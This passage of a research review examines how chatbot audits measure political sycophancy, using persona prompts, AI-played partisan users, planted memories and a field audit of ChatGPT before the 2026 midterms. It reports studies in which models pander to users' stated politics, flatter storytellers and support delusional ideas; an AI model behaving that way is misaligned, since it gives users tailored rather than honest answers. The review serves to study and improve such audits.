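### Accommodation or instruction-following

If the models treated "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request for a conservative voice, the 14–43% result mainly shows that they can write like conservatives when asked.

Törnberg and Schimmel accept that instruction-following almost certainly contributes to the shift, but argue that it can't be the only cause. Across the six models, those with a stronger left lean tended to shift further right for the conservative asker (a correlation of +0.80). If the line worked only as an instruction, they argue, the models with the strongest left lean should have shifted least.

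That prediction is doubtful, because a model's default answer is a poor guide to how well it can play a role. The models in Bućan and colleagues' study took on both left-wing and right-wing roles. Suppose three models have baselines of -0.6, -0.4 and -0.2, and each reaches +0.4 when told to answer as a conservative. Their shifts are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. The correlation between how far left a model starts and how far it shifts is +1, even though all three end at the same score.

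Such a correlation can arise even if the models end up in different places. If B is a model's baseline and E is its score for the conservative asker, its left lean is -B and its shift is E - B. Since B is part of both, they tend to rise together. If B and E are unrelated across models and have standard deviations σ_B and σ_E, the expected correlation between lean and shift is

r = σ_B / √(σ_B² + σ_E²)

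This is 0.71 if the endpoints vary as much as the baselines, and 0.80 if they vary three quarters as much.

Readers can check how far this objection holds using the scores that Törnberg and Schimmel published for the 30 most partisan questions. Each score is a distance from Democrats, so a low score means a left-leaning answer.

| Model | No cue | Conservative Republican | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
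| GPT-5 | 0.172 | 0.816 | 0.644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.216 | 0.748 | 0.532 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.258 | 0.675 | 0.417 |
| GPT-4o | 0.276 | 0.645 | 0.369 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.297 | 0.804 | 0.507 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.313 | 0.653 | 0.340 |

Here the correlation between left lean and shift is 0.83, close to the published figure. The models' endpoints vary about 1.4 times as much as their baselines, so the models did not all reach the same endpoint. For that much variation, the formula gives an expected correlation of 0.57. The observed correlation is higher because the models that started furthest left also tended to end furthest right.

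An auditor should look at this tendency because the endpoint isn't calculated from the baseline. The correlation between left lean and endpoint is 0.55, but it drops to 0.18 without GPT-5, which has both the lowest baseline and the highest endpoint. Six models are also too few to settle the matter. Even the published correlation of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval of about -0.03 to 0.98.

The study has more persuasive evidence from two of its six conditions, in which the asker was a researcher "studying policy attitudes" at either the progressive Center for American Progress or the conservative Heritage Foundation. Mentioning Heritage moved answers to the right, while mentioning the Center for American Progress had little effect. This was the same asymmetry as with the party labels, but smaller. A sentence about someone's employer can hardly be taken as a request for a conservative voice.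 The biographies in *Framing the Narrative* also describe the user without asking for a particular kind of view, and they still moved the answers.

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* comes closest to separating the explanations. It tested 13 models with a description of the user's political type, a stated opinion, both or neither. A model that tailors its answers to please the user should respond strongly to a stated opinion, which is the best evidence of what the user wants to hear. Some models did, including Llama 3.3 70B. On a scale from -10 to +10, its answers differed by 10.3 points between users who stated right-wing and left-wing opinions, and by 4.6 points between users described as right-wing and left-wing.

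Kimi K2.5's answers, by contrast, differed by 15.8 points depending on the user's stated identity, but they moved away from the user's side when the user stated only an opinion. Among the 13 models, those that responded more to identity generally responded less to opinion (correlation of -0.76).

The most informative case is a user described in the prompt as a committed conservative who argues for a left-wing position. For this user, Kimi K2.5's answers moved 6.9 points to the right and GPT-OSS-120B's moved 6.8. Agreeing with the user's argument would have moved them left, so the models seem to have given the views of a typical conservative. The three AI judges' scores differed more for users with both an identity and an opinion, so the exact sizes of the shifts are uncertain, but shifts this large are unlikely to be scoring errors.

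Chatbots probably both accommodate the user and treat the stated politics as an instruction, in proportions that differ between models. Either way, someone who has just called themselves a conservative Republican gets an answer that leans right. The distinction matters when the chatbot learns the user's politics in another way. If the wording no longer resembles an instruction, a model that accommodates the user should still shift its answers, while one that only follows instructions should not.

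### What a cleaner test would vary

A better experiment would first separate who is asking from whose views the model is asked to give. One prompt could read "I'm a conservative Republican. What do you think, speaking for yourself?" Another could read "What would a conservative Republican think?" and give no information about the asker. A shift under the first prompt would be better evidence that the model accommodates the user, and the second would show how far its answers move when it is asked to play the role.

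A third prompt could begin "My neighbour is a conservative Republican" and then ask for the model's own view. Neither accommodation nor an instruction should have much effect here. If the answer still moves to the right, the model is probably reacting to the words "conservative Republican" themselves.

The experiment should also separate the user's identity from the answer the user wants. For example, a conservative teacher might ask for the strongest liberal argument to use in class, or a Republican might mention supporting a higher minimum wage. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) similarly had left-wing and right-wing users defend the same position in longer conversations.

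To reduce the ceiling effect, the researchers could choose questions on which a model's no-cue answers are equally far from Democrats' and Republicans' answers. They would need separate runs to choose the questions and to measure the baseline. Otherwise they would select some questions that looked balanced only by chance, and the baseline would appear more central than it is. The questions should also cover several topics, because accommodation may depend on the subject. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) found in scripted conversations that Grok accommodated only conservatives on abortion.

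Finally, the test needs more models. If the true correlation between left lean and endpoint were 0.55, researchers would need about two dozen models for an 80% chance of distinguishing it from zero. Several versions from the same company would add less information than the same number of models from different companies, because they often share training data and methods.

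## Conversations with AI-played partisan users

To avoid an explicit party label, some researchers have a second language model play the user, whose politics show only in what it argues. This design is the closest chatbot equivalent to a feed sock puppet, and the user's early messages serve as the seeding. It also brings back the problem, avoided by single questions, that two runs with the same persona can turn into quite different conversations, because each reply influences the user's next message.

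### A DeepSeek model argues with ChatGPT and Grok

In January and February 2026, James Bisbee, Joshua Clinton, Jennifer Larson and Diana Da In Lee of Vanderbilt University audited ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) for the paper *AI Pandering*. A DeepSeek model played five personas: an extreme liberal, a mainstream liberal, a centrist, a mainstream conservative and an extreme conservative. Each persona could take a confrontational, curious or affirming tone. The researchers ran each of the 15 combinations 100 times, with conversations about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. They then repeated the audit with Grok.

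The personas never named their ideology. Their prompts listed values and beliefs for each topic and told them to write short messages, like social media posts, and to persuade the other side. A persona ended the chat with the codeword GOODDRAGON if it judged that it had succeeded, or BADDRAGON if it judged the case hopeless. Some conversations reached a turn limit first.

The researchers also measured how similar each reply was to the message it answered, using the same kind of comparison between lists of numbers that Cen and colleagues used. As a noise floor, they paired messages with replies from other conversations:

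excess similarity = similarity(message, its own reply) - similarity(message, a reply from another conversation)

Both conversations involve the same persona and topic, so the vocabulary they share does not affect the excess. A reply that repeats a claim to reject it will also resemble the claim, so a positive excess shows that the chatbot responded to what the user wrote, but not that it agreed. The comparison can also miss accommodation. If a chatbot gave every conservative the same flattering answer, replies from other conversations would be just as similar, and the excess would be zero.

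### Agreement, sources and facts

According to the abstract of *AI Pandering*, the chatbots converged on the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. They converged early, and each further round added only 0.0016 to a similarity score that was mostly between 0.65 and 0.8.

Recommendations of news sources also depended on the persona. Grok had a baseline lean, recommending sources further right than ChatGPT's and suggesting Fox News to a wider range of personas. It also strongly accommodated the personas' politics. The two conservative personas received 95% of its recommendations of outlets that AllSides rates as right-wing, and the two liberal personas received 81% of its recommendations of left-wing outlets.

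Book recommendations followed a similar pattern, with some surprises. About two thirds of ChatGPT's recommendations of George Orwell went to the extreme conservative.

Bisbee and colleagues ended every session with the same six factual questions. Three asked for a confidence level from 0 to 100, and the answers to these varied more with the persona than the answers to the three open-ended questions did. The open-ended answers differed clearly on only one subject.

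| Open question | What the researchers counted | ChatGPT | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did many illegal immigrants vote in 2020? | Flat denials | 60–70% for extreme conservatives, over 85% for centrists and liberals | About 65% for extreme conservatives, about 75% for liberals |
| Do vaccines do more harm than good? | Flat denials | Nearly 100% for everyone | Over 90% for most, 85–90% for extreme conservatives in two tones |
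| What is the main cause of global warming? | Mentions of natural causes | Generally under 10%, no political pattern | Under 20%, slightly more for conservatives |

When the chatbots didn't flatly deny the claim about illegal voting, they usually acknowledged "concerns" and then reported that investigations had found no evidence. Their emphasis and firmness changed far more than the facts they gave.

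The personas had not debated climate, so different answers to the climate question across personas would suggest that the chatbot had formed a general picture of the user, whereas a softer answer about illegal voting may just be a polite response to someone who has complained about it for several messages. ChatGPT's open answers on climate did not vary with the persona.

### Claims that are not opposites

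The personas differ in their claims as well as their identities, and their claims often don't contradict one another. The extreme conservative believes that people have a right to question official medical claims, while the mainstream liberal believes that medical professionals and regulators should determine vaccine safety. A chatbot could agree with both without changing its position. Some of the liberal claims are also correct, such as the claim that American elections are overwhelmingly secure. High rates of agreement with both sides therefore don't prove that the chatbot panders.

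The centrist persona takes positions too, arguing that vaccines are broadly safe and that claims of widespread fraud lack evidence. The audit therefore has no neutral baseline from which to measure accommodation to each side.

Elbouanani and colleagues addressed the first problem by assigning each simulated user a position independently of the user's politics. A left-wing and a right-wing user might both oppose a tax increase, the first because it burdens workers and the second because it is state overreach. Four open models from the Qwen and Llama families debated these users for five turns on the statements of the Political Compass Test, and AI judges recorded whether each reply accepted the user's argument. The researchers also ran debates in which the simulated users chose their own positions, and others based on messages real people wrote on Debate.org. The table gives the share of final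 replies that accepted the user's argument.

| User | Real messages | AI-played, chooses own position | AI-played, assigned progressive position | AI-played, assigned conservative position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 39.0% | 81.9% | 80.1% | 37.0% |
| Radical right | 3.3% | 18.6% | 45.9% | 10.8% |

When users chose their own positions, the models were 36.5 percentage points more likely to accept an argument from a left-wing user than from a right-wing one, after statistical controls. When both users defended the same position, the gap was 13.6 points. Well over half of the original gap seems to come from the positions users chose. The two users still gave different reasons for the same position, and the models may have preferred the left-wing user's reasons, so the remaining gap can't be attributed purely to identity.

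These models favoured the left, whereas the models in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment moved furthest for a self-declared conservative. A left-leaning model can move a long way towards conservatives and still accept fewer of their arguments. That doesn't fully explain the difference, because left-wing users were more likely to persuade a model even when it had started out opposed to them. It may also matter that the studies tested different models and that these users had no party label that a model could take as an instruction.

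The preference persisted when both debaters were in the same conversation. The models favoured the left-wing participant in 61% of eligible Debate.org comparisons and the right-wing participant in 33%. After further training on articles from Grokipedia, the encyclopedia of Elon Musk's xAI, the smallest model's preference for left-wing over right-wing users fell to about zero, compared with 13.1 points after training on Wikipedia's versions of the same articles.

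### Asking for an opinion or arguing for one

The personas in *AI Pandering* were told to persuade, so some of the convergence may be a response to pressure that models would show on any topic. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás et al., 2026) compared two kinds of pressure. Claude Opus 4.6 played users who were for, against or undecided on 38 claims in Brazilian Portuguese about politics, economics, science and philosophy. The user either kept asking for the model's opinion for five turns or argued without ever asking for it.

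A model mirrored users on a topic if it ended up agreeing with a position when talking to its supporter and disagreeing with it when talking to its opponent. Across 13 models, the median mirroring rate was 50% of topics when users asked questions and 79% when they argued. The second rate is about 1.6 times the first, although the abstract reports an increase of two to three times. Llama 4 Maverick rose from 34% to 95%, while Kimi K2 fell from 32% to 24%. Claude Haiku 4.5 mirrored users on only 8% of topics when they argued, and on 21% it either pushed back against both sides or stayed neutral with both.

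Part of the increase may come from the scoring. When users never asked for an opinion, the AI judge had to decide whether the model had conceded, resisted or stayed balanced, and a model that grants a few good points can look as if it has changed sides. The comparison still shows that an audit's instructions to its simulated users can affect the result as much as the users' politics. Audits should report results separately for personas that ask questions and personas that campaign.

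### When the simulated user keeps the score

In *AI Pandering*, the persona judges whether the chatbot now agrees with it, so the agreement rate depends partly on how easily the persona is satisfied. This could explain an inconsistency in the results. According to one version of the abstract, pandering is strongest among "ideologically extreme and confrontational personas", while the version posted in March 2026 mentions only the extreme ones. But in the supplement, averaged over the five personas, conversations ended in agreement 87% of the time when the user was affirming, 82% when curious and 67% when confrontational. The confrontational tone had the lowest rate for four of the five personas.

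Other measures give the claim little more support. Confrontational users ranked between the other two groups on text similarity, and chatbots encouraged them to take political action slightly less often on average. Answers about illegal voting, however, varied somewhat more with ideology when users were confrontational. The low agreement rate may mean that chatbots resist rude users, or that a persona told to suspect bad faith rarely acknowledges that the chatbot has agreed with it. An independent judge that reads the transcript without the persona's verdict could distinguish between these explanations.

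A persona might also drift towards the chatbot's view while the chatbot moves towards the persona's. To check, Bisbee and colleagues had GPT-4o read every conversation and rate whether the persona had kept its position. In most combinations of persona, tone and topic, the persona kept its position in over 85% of conversations. Personas almost never abandoned their position completely, and the highest rate was 11%, for curious centrists discussing elections. Confrontational personas hardly moved, yet two thirds of their conversations ended in agreement, so drift can't be the main explanation for the agreement. GPT-4o was also the model under audit, which weakens the check.

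GPT-4o had more trouble identifying the personas from their opening messages. It usually distinguished liberals from conservatives, but confused the two conservative personas and mistook some extreme conservatives for extreme liberals. It also labelled 70% of the affirming openings as curious and only 11% as affirming, so comparisons between these two tones are weak.

### How real users differ

AI-played users tend to be agreeable. Readers of AI-written Reddit discussions in *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) often said that the participants agreed with one another too much. In a test of AI agents, *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found polite expressions such as "please" and "thank you" in 39% of simulated users' turns, compared with 20% of human users'. If DeepSeek's personas share this tendency, they may declare agreement too early.

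AI-played users probably also reveal too much. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) had language models attempt the same tasks as people in 1,000 real chatbot conversations. The real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while simulators that worked from a prompt wrote between 309 and 2,102. The simulated users also disclosed more about themselves and gave more positive feedback.

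Simulated users can also react differently from real ones. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examines this using WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Huang selected replies in which the chatbot had clearly challenged or endorsed a view the user had stated, then had a model write the user's next message. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. A simulator based on GPT-6 Luna pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

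Luna reacted mainly to whether the chatbot seemed to be right. Luna was playing the person who had made the claim, but still objected 16% of the time when the chatbot endorsed a correct claim and 58% of the time when it endorsed an incorrect one. A simulated election denier with this habit might argue against a chatbot that had just agreed with it. Two larger Claude models adjusted their pushback to challenges much as real users did, but pushed back far too often overall. Huang didn't test DeepSeek, and concludes that researchers need to check each simulator separately.

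Bisbee and colleagues call their estimates a ceiling because their personas express political views more clearly and consistently than most people do. Debates run by Elbouanani and colleagues support this, since AI-played left-wing users won acceptance about twice as often as the people who wrote real messages. But those messages were originally written to another person, and few of the real debates lasted five turns. A persona that is slow to concede victory also lowers the agreement rate, so the ceiling claim is better supported for the chatbot's ability to detect politics than for the study's numbers as a whole.

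### Giving every user the same script

A fixed script avoids drift and gives every run the same user messages, but the user can't react to the system's replies. Timoneda used this approach in 7,500 conversations with six systems, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3. In most conversations, the user revealed a view over seven messages, then asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. In others, the user asked without revealing anything, which provided the baseline that *AI Pandering* lacks.

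Timoneda also included a topic with no political stakes, pineapple on pizza. All six systems shifted their answers towards the user's taste, so they could adapt to users. On climate change, GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave skeptics and believers nearly the same answer, but Grok played down the problem for skeptics.

On abortion, GPT refused to take a position in 7% of its answers. On a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), it averaged 6.8 with no persona, 8.4 for strong liberals and 4.8 for strong conservatives. Timoneda considers this unequal treatment, because liberals got strongly liberal answers while conservatives got moderate ones. Measured from the baseline, however, GPT moved 1.6 points towards liberals and 2.0 towards conservatives. Most of the inequality comes from its starting point. (The baseline uses only first answers, while the other averages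 include the answers under pressure, so the comparison is approximate.)

The other systems refused 76–100% of the time, and whether they answered could depend on the user's politics. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives and 3% of its answers to everyone else.

Systems that refused the final question had not always stayed neutral before it. DeepSeek refused about three quarters of the direct questions on abortion, but its earlier replies had already varied with the user's politics. Its replies to the user's last statement of their views averaged 6.9 for strong liberals and 2.9 for strong conservatives. An audit that records only the final answer can therefore miss earlier accommodation.

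The script also allowed a comparison of two versions of Grok. With refusals scored as 5, the average changed little: it was 5.1 for Grok 3 in February 2026 and 4.7 for Grok 4.3 in July. But among answers that took a position, Grok 3's answers to strong liberals averaged 9.2, while Grok 4.3's averaged between 3.9 and 4.7. Grok 4.3 still gave strong conservatives firmly anti-abortion answers. The February data come from an earlier archive that was not part of the preregistered study.

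### Partisan words in real conversations

To see whether pandering occurs outside simulations, Bisbee and colleagues examined about 838,000 English conversations in WildChat. They found only 39 users who called themselves liberal and three who called themselves conservative, too few to compare directly, so they used vocabulary instead. Their list of 60 pairs of terms included "illegal immigrant" and "undocumented worker", and "death tax" and "estate tax". After removing conversations in which the user had asked for a partisan text, they scored the user's and the chatbot's words in each conversation from -1 (all liberal terms) to +1 (all conservative terms).

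In 7,674 political conversations, the chatbot's score was on average 0.32 points higher for each one-point increase in the user's score. A user who used only conservative terms would get a reply scoring 0.64 points higher than one who used only liberal terms. The slope stayed the same after controls for topic, country and model version.

Some of this is probably normal conversation. A chatbot that repeats "death tax" from a user's question may do so for clarity. In other pairs on the list, the two phrases describe different things. A reply to a question about "voter fraud" will use that phrase even if it debunks the idea, and switching to "voter suppression" would change the subject. Controlling for topic doesn't solve this, because both phrases fall under elections.

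ChatGPT was probably echoing the wording of each chat rather than adapting to the person's politics. The strongest evidence for this comes from people who had several conversations. Many switched between liberal and conservative vocabulary from one chat to the next, more often than people usually change their politics, and ChatGPT's wording followed theirs even more closely, with a slope of 0.42.

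The experiments with partisan terms in *Framing the Narrative* showed that echoed words can still affect the substance of an answer. The WildChat analysis did not measure positions, and its conversations involved GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it is weak evidence of how today's chatbots treat their users.

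## Memory, logged-in accounts and real users

Most people use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini through an app or website, logged in to an account that may remember months of earlier chats. A stateless query bypasses the app and uses no account history. Before applying results from such queries to the app, an auditor needs to know whether the model behaves the same way there, and whether invented users resemble real ones.

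### Comparing the API with the app

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) at Stanford sent identical questions to chatbot apps and their APIs. They tested seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) covering subjects such as mathematics, general knowledge, social bias and sycophancy. They used new accounts with memory off, opened a fresh chat for every question, and submitted each question to the app and the API within seconds of each other. They also turned off web search where they could, and asked Gemini, which has no off switch for it, not to search.

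Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the app, and answers were more consistent. When the researchers asked the same question twice, one answer was right and the other wrong in 3.1% of cases through the API and 5.2% in the app. A noise floor measured through the API may therefore be too low for the app.

The team then tried to make the API behave like the app. Adding versions of the apps' system prompts that circulate online made the API about as inconsistent as the app, but the average accuracy gap (ignoring its direction) only fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the settings for randomness and reasoning didn't reliably close the gap either. Companies don't reveal which version of a model runs in the app, so some of the gap may come from comparing different versions.

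None of the nine benchmarks measures partisan slant. The sycophancy test is the most relevant to a persona audit. It presents a personal conflict in two versions with the blame reversed and counts how often the model sides with the storyteller in both. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points worse on this test in the app than through the API, and one version of Gemini 3 Flash scored 19 points worse. Extra sycophancy in the app could change how much a model accommodates a persona, as well as its baseline lean.

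An auditor can't add a fixed correction to API results to estimate how the app behaves. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, had a language model play users with conspiratorial or delusional ideas in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and support for delusions, through the API as in the app. The difference was smaller for GPT-5 and in the opposite direction. When the team retested one API model two months later, its behaviour had reversed. The study didn't measure partisan slant.

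The closest thing to a partisan comparison is a small check in the supplement to Jaidka and Furniturewala's *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps*. They typed about 80 American queries into ChatGPT's website with memory off, then repeated them with GPT-4o connected to one of two outside search services. A table gives the political leaning of the articles each setup returned.

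| Setup | Left | Right | Unrated | Right minus left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT website | 55% | 6% | 39% | -49 points |
| GPT-4o with NewsAPI | 72% | 22% | 6% | -50 points |
| GPT-4o with Bing | 35% | 57% | 8% | +22 points |

With NewsAPI, the articles leaned left by almost the same margin as on the website, but with Bing they leaned right. The website's figure is uncertain because a large share of articles were unrated. Even so, an auditor who attaches a search service to an API model can change whether its sources lean left or right.

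### Written profiles and 800 real users

Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, tested whether sock puppets can stand in for real chatbot users. They paid 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste 13 prompts, none of them about politics, into their own accounts and copy back the answers. Nine asked for recommendations, such as films, restaurants or companies, and four were test questions on medicine and morality.

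The researchers also sent the prompts to the same models through the API, first as stateless queries and then with three kinds of sock puppet. The first had a random past conversation from WildChat placed before the question. The second had past messages chosen for relevance to the question, and the third had a written profile of the user.

The models' answers were much more uniform in stateless queries than in real accounts. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla in 93% of stateless queries but 35% of queries from real accounts. The two sock puppets with past conversations also got less varied recommendations than real users did, while those with written profiles tended to get more varied ones.

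A written profile gives the model a few personal facts directly, whereas a real account's history is mostly about other things. Audits that use such profiles may therefore overstate how much chatbots adapt to ordinary people. This is only indirect evidence about politics, because recommendations can vary widely without favouring the left or right. Some of the variation among real users may also have come from the app itself, since Wang, Baumann and colleagues found its answers less consistent even with memory off.

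### What ChatGPT remembers about people

An auditor who wants to build a realistic memory needs to know what real ones contain. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories from ChatGPT histories donated by 80 people, mostly in Europe and the United States. Of these memories, ChatGPT had created 96% without being asked, and 52% described the user's psychology, including goals, feelings and beliefs. One recorded a fear of failure in major career decisions.

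Only 7% of the memories contained "special category" data, a class in European privacy law that includes political opinions, religion and health. Health data was the most common kind. These shares are approximate because GPT-4o classified the memories, and it agreed with human annotators about 74% of the time on a sample. Still, a memory such as "The user is a Republican" must be fairly unusual. If ChatGPT can infer someone's politics from memory, it probably does so more often from indirect clues, such as a job or a cause the person supports.

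### Planting political views in an account

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tried to give new ChatGPT accounts a political memory without naming a party. They wrote four opinions for a Democratic persona and four opposing ones for a Republican persona, on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes. They put these in either the account's custom instructions or its memory.

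ChatGPT saved nothing to memory when the researchers repeated the statements up to ten times, so they argued for each view in conversation until ChatGPT saved it.

| View | Democratic persona | Republican persona |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Saved after 8 prompts | Saved after 5 prompts |
| Guns | Saved after 1 prompt | Not saved after 11 prompts, but saved at once after the abortion view |
| DEI programmes | Saved after 1 prompt | Not saved after 20 prompts, then saved on a direct order to remember |
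| Vaccination | Saved after 6 prompts | Not saved after 10 prompts, then saved on a direct order to remember |

ChatGPT kept arguing against the Republican persona's views on DEI and vaccination. The two memories therefore came from different kinds of conversation, so the accounts were not well matched even though the original statements were. An auditor who gave both accounts the same number of prompts would have fully seeded the liberal account's memory but only partly seeded the conservative account's. The accounts could then receive different answers because their stored memories differed, even if ChatGPT used both memories in the same way.

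The researchers asked each persona eight questions. When asked for three ways to improve America, the chatbot suggested finishing physical barriers at the border and setting term limits for Congress to the account with Republican custom instructions. It suggested automatic voter registration and clean energy to the account with Democratic instructions. The Republican memory had a milder effect, with suggestions such as supporting local businesses and teaching national history. All the answers about the effects of climate change were similar.

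Karadal and Keküllüoğlu also measured how many words the answers shared, using Jaccard similarity. Answers for a user with no stated views overlapped more with those for the Democratic persona (0.31 with memory and 0.32 with custom instructions) than with those for the Republican persona (0.25 and 0.26). They see this as support for the view that ChatGPT leans left.

The measure may be too crude for that conclusion. The Republican persona's answers from memory and from custom instructions had a similarity of only 0.23, no higher than the 0.24 between the Republican and Democratic memory accounts. The researchers also repeated only two of the eight questions, so most of the comparisons have no noise floor. The border suggestion is better evidence of accommodation than the word counts, but it comes from a single answer.

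### One sentence of memory

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) avoided the difficulty of planting memories by writing them directly into the model's input. It ran six current models from OpenAI and Anthropic inside an open-source program that lets a researcher see and change everything the model receives. Each model answered five questions about the 2026 midterms, either with no memory or with a short one such as "The user identifies as a Republican."

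Hagar also gave every model the same ten articles as search results for each question: three from left-leaning publishers, three from centrist ones, three from right-leaning ones, and one that promoted a false claim or conspiracy theory. Differences between users therefore couldn't come from differences in the search results.

The slant score covers the first three articles cited in an answer. It is the number from right-leaning publishers minus the number from left-leaning ones, divided by the number of articles counted. Over 3,000 trials, the memories had these average effects:

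| Memory | Change in slant score |
|---|---|
| Republican | +0.125 |
| Democrat | -0.035 (not significant) |
| Distrusts mainstream media and has a theory about election integrity | +0.123 |
| College professor | -0.04 (not significant) |
| Real estate broker | -0.03 (not significant) |
| Keeps a houseplant | No detectable change |

The Republican memory's effect is equivalent to replacing a left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in about one in five answers. When analyzed separately, only two models, both from OpenAI, showed a significant shift.

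The models accommodated Republicans more than Democrats, by 0.09. As Hagar notes, the models' citations already leaned left without a memory, by 0.10 to 0.36, so they had less room to move further left. The Republican memory moved the score about a tenth of the way to the right-hand end of the scale, and the Democratic memory about a twentieth of the way to the left-hand end. But the Democratic shift could plausibly have been as large as 0.072, which is also about a tenth of the way. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the models accommodated Republicans more relative to the room available.

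Professors are among the most Democratic occupational groups in America and real estate brokers among the most Republican, but a memory that the user held either job had no significant effect on the sources cited. If the memories in real accounts contain more clues of this kind than party labels, their effect on sources may be small. A stated taste in news had a much larger effect than any political identity. A memory that the user liked to read a particular publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to be among the first three sources cited.

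These results address a gap that CJR's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) pointed out in April: no study had directly tested how personalisation affects the news sources a chatbot presents. But they come from Hagar's own program, and commercial apps may select and phrase memories differently.

### Two weeks of real conversations

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, a study by researchers at MIT and Penn State, used real conversations from 38 students. Over about two weeks, each student sent an average of 90 queries to a chatbot built for the study. The researchers then gave several models either a student's full conversation history or a memory profile summarizing what that history revealed about the student.

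The first test used personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the storyteller to be in the wrong. The researchers counted how often a model failed to suggest any fault. Memory profiles raised this rate by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. The full conversations raised it by only 12, 2 and 4 points. The researchers suspect that the profile's instruction to personalise mattered more than the personal information. Neither form of context significantly changed GPT-5.1's rate.

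For the political test, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each explained possible government policies on subjects such as abortion, immigration and taxes, with and without access to the student's conversations. The students saw both versions in random order and rated from 1 to 4 how close each was to their own views. On average, access to the conversations made no significant difference to the ratings.

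The researchers also asked both models to guess each student's politics. The students judged GPT-4.1 Mini's guesses at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45%. When a model guessed accurately, its explanations were about 0.25 to 0.5 points closer to the student's views than when it couldn't infer the student's politics. Students who reveal their politics may also differ from the others in other ways, so the guess may not explain the whole difference. But the result suggests that an average over all users can hide a larger effect on those whose politics the model has inferred.

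### Princeton's audit before the midterms

The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports a field audit, in which real people asked ChatGPT the test questions from their own accounts. The Princeton researchers wanted to include the personalisation that API audits leave out. They mention MIT's LLM Election Observatory, a dashboard described in *Hey AI, who should I vote for this year?* (Abazorius, 2026), as an example of an audit that doesn't reflect how people use chatbots.

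The team recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, the participants told the researchers their party, ideology and voting plans, which the researchers did not share with ChatGPT. Each participant then installed a browser extension that sent the questions through their own account and recorded the answers.

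Some questions asked where the Senate candidates stood on an issue or what had happened at a local campaign event. Others were about the current administration, such as "How have the tariffs affected the country?" Others named the issue the user cared about most and asked whom to vote for. The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off.

Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated every answer from -3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They saw all four answers to a question together, in random order, without knowing which had used memory. Seeing the answers together makes small differences easier to notice, but may also lead judges to exaggerate them.

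Republicans and Democrats differ in age, religion and much else, but the researchers didn't need to match users on these traits because they compared answers within each person's account. The two settings differed only in whether ChatGPT could use its memory.

### How the repeated answers give a noise floor

Like twin accounts in a feed audit, the two memory-off answers show how much the scores differ by chance. If P1 and P2 are the scores with memory on, and T1 and T2 the scores with it off, the calculation is

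excess = average of |P - T| over the four possible pairs - |T1 - T2|

Suppose the memory-off answers score -1 and -0.5, and the memory-on answers score 0 and +0.5. Comparing each memory-off answer with each memory-on answer gives gaps of 1, 0.5, 1.5 and 1, which average 1. The two memory-off answers differ by 0.5, so the excess is 0.5. An auditor with only one memory-off answer would have attributed the whole gap to memory.

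Across the audit, the excess averaged 0.12 standard deviations (p < 0.001), or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. It was largest for questions about the news.

A positive excess shows that memory changed the scores, but it may not have pushed them in a particular direction. If memory made the scores 20% more spread out without moving their average, the gap between the settings would be about 10% larger than the gap between two memory-off answers. A diagram in the Princeton post describes a slightly different calculation, which subtracts the gap between answers "in the same setting". If that calculation includes the gap between P1 and P2, it would remove most of this problem.

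The researchers therefore also measured direction. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party (p < 0.05). More randomness alone wouldn't produce this shift, but the evidence for the shift is weaker than for the excess. If the p-value is only just below 0.05, the true shift could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.2 standard deviations.

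### A small average shift

A shift of 0.10 standard deviations is about 0.08 points on the judges' scale, or 0.03 on a scale from -1 to +1. This is far smaller than the shifts in experiments where users state their party in the prompt. One likely reason is that ChatGPT had not clearly inferred many participants' politics. If it had inferred them for only a third of the participants and adapted only to those, the average shift of 0.10 would mean a shift of 0.30 standard deviations for that third.

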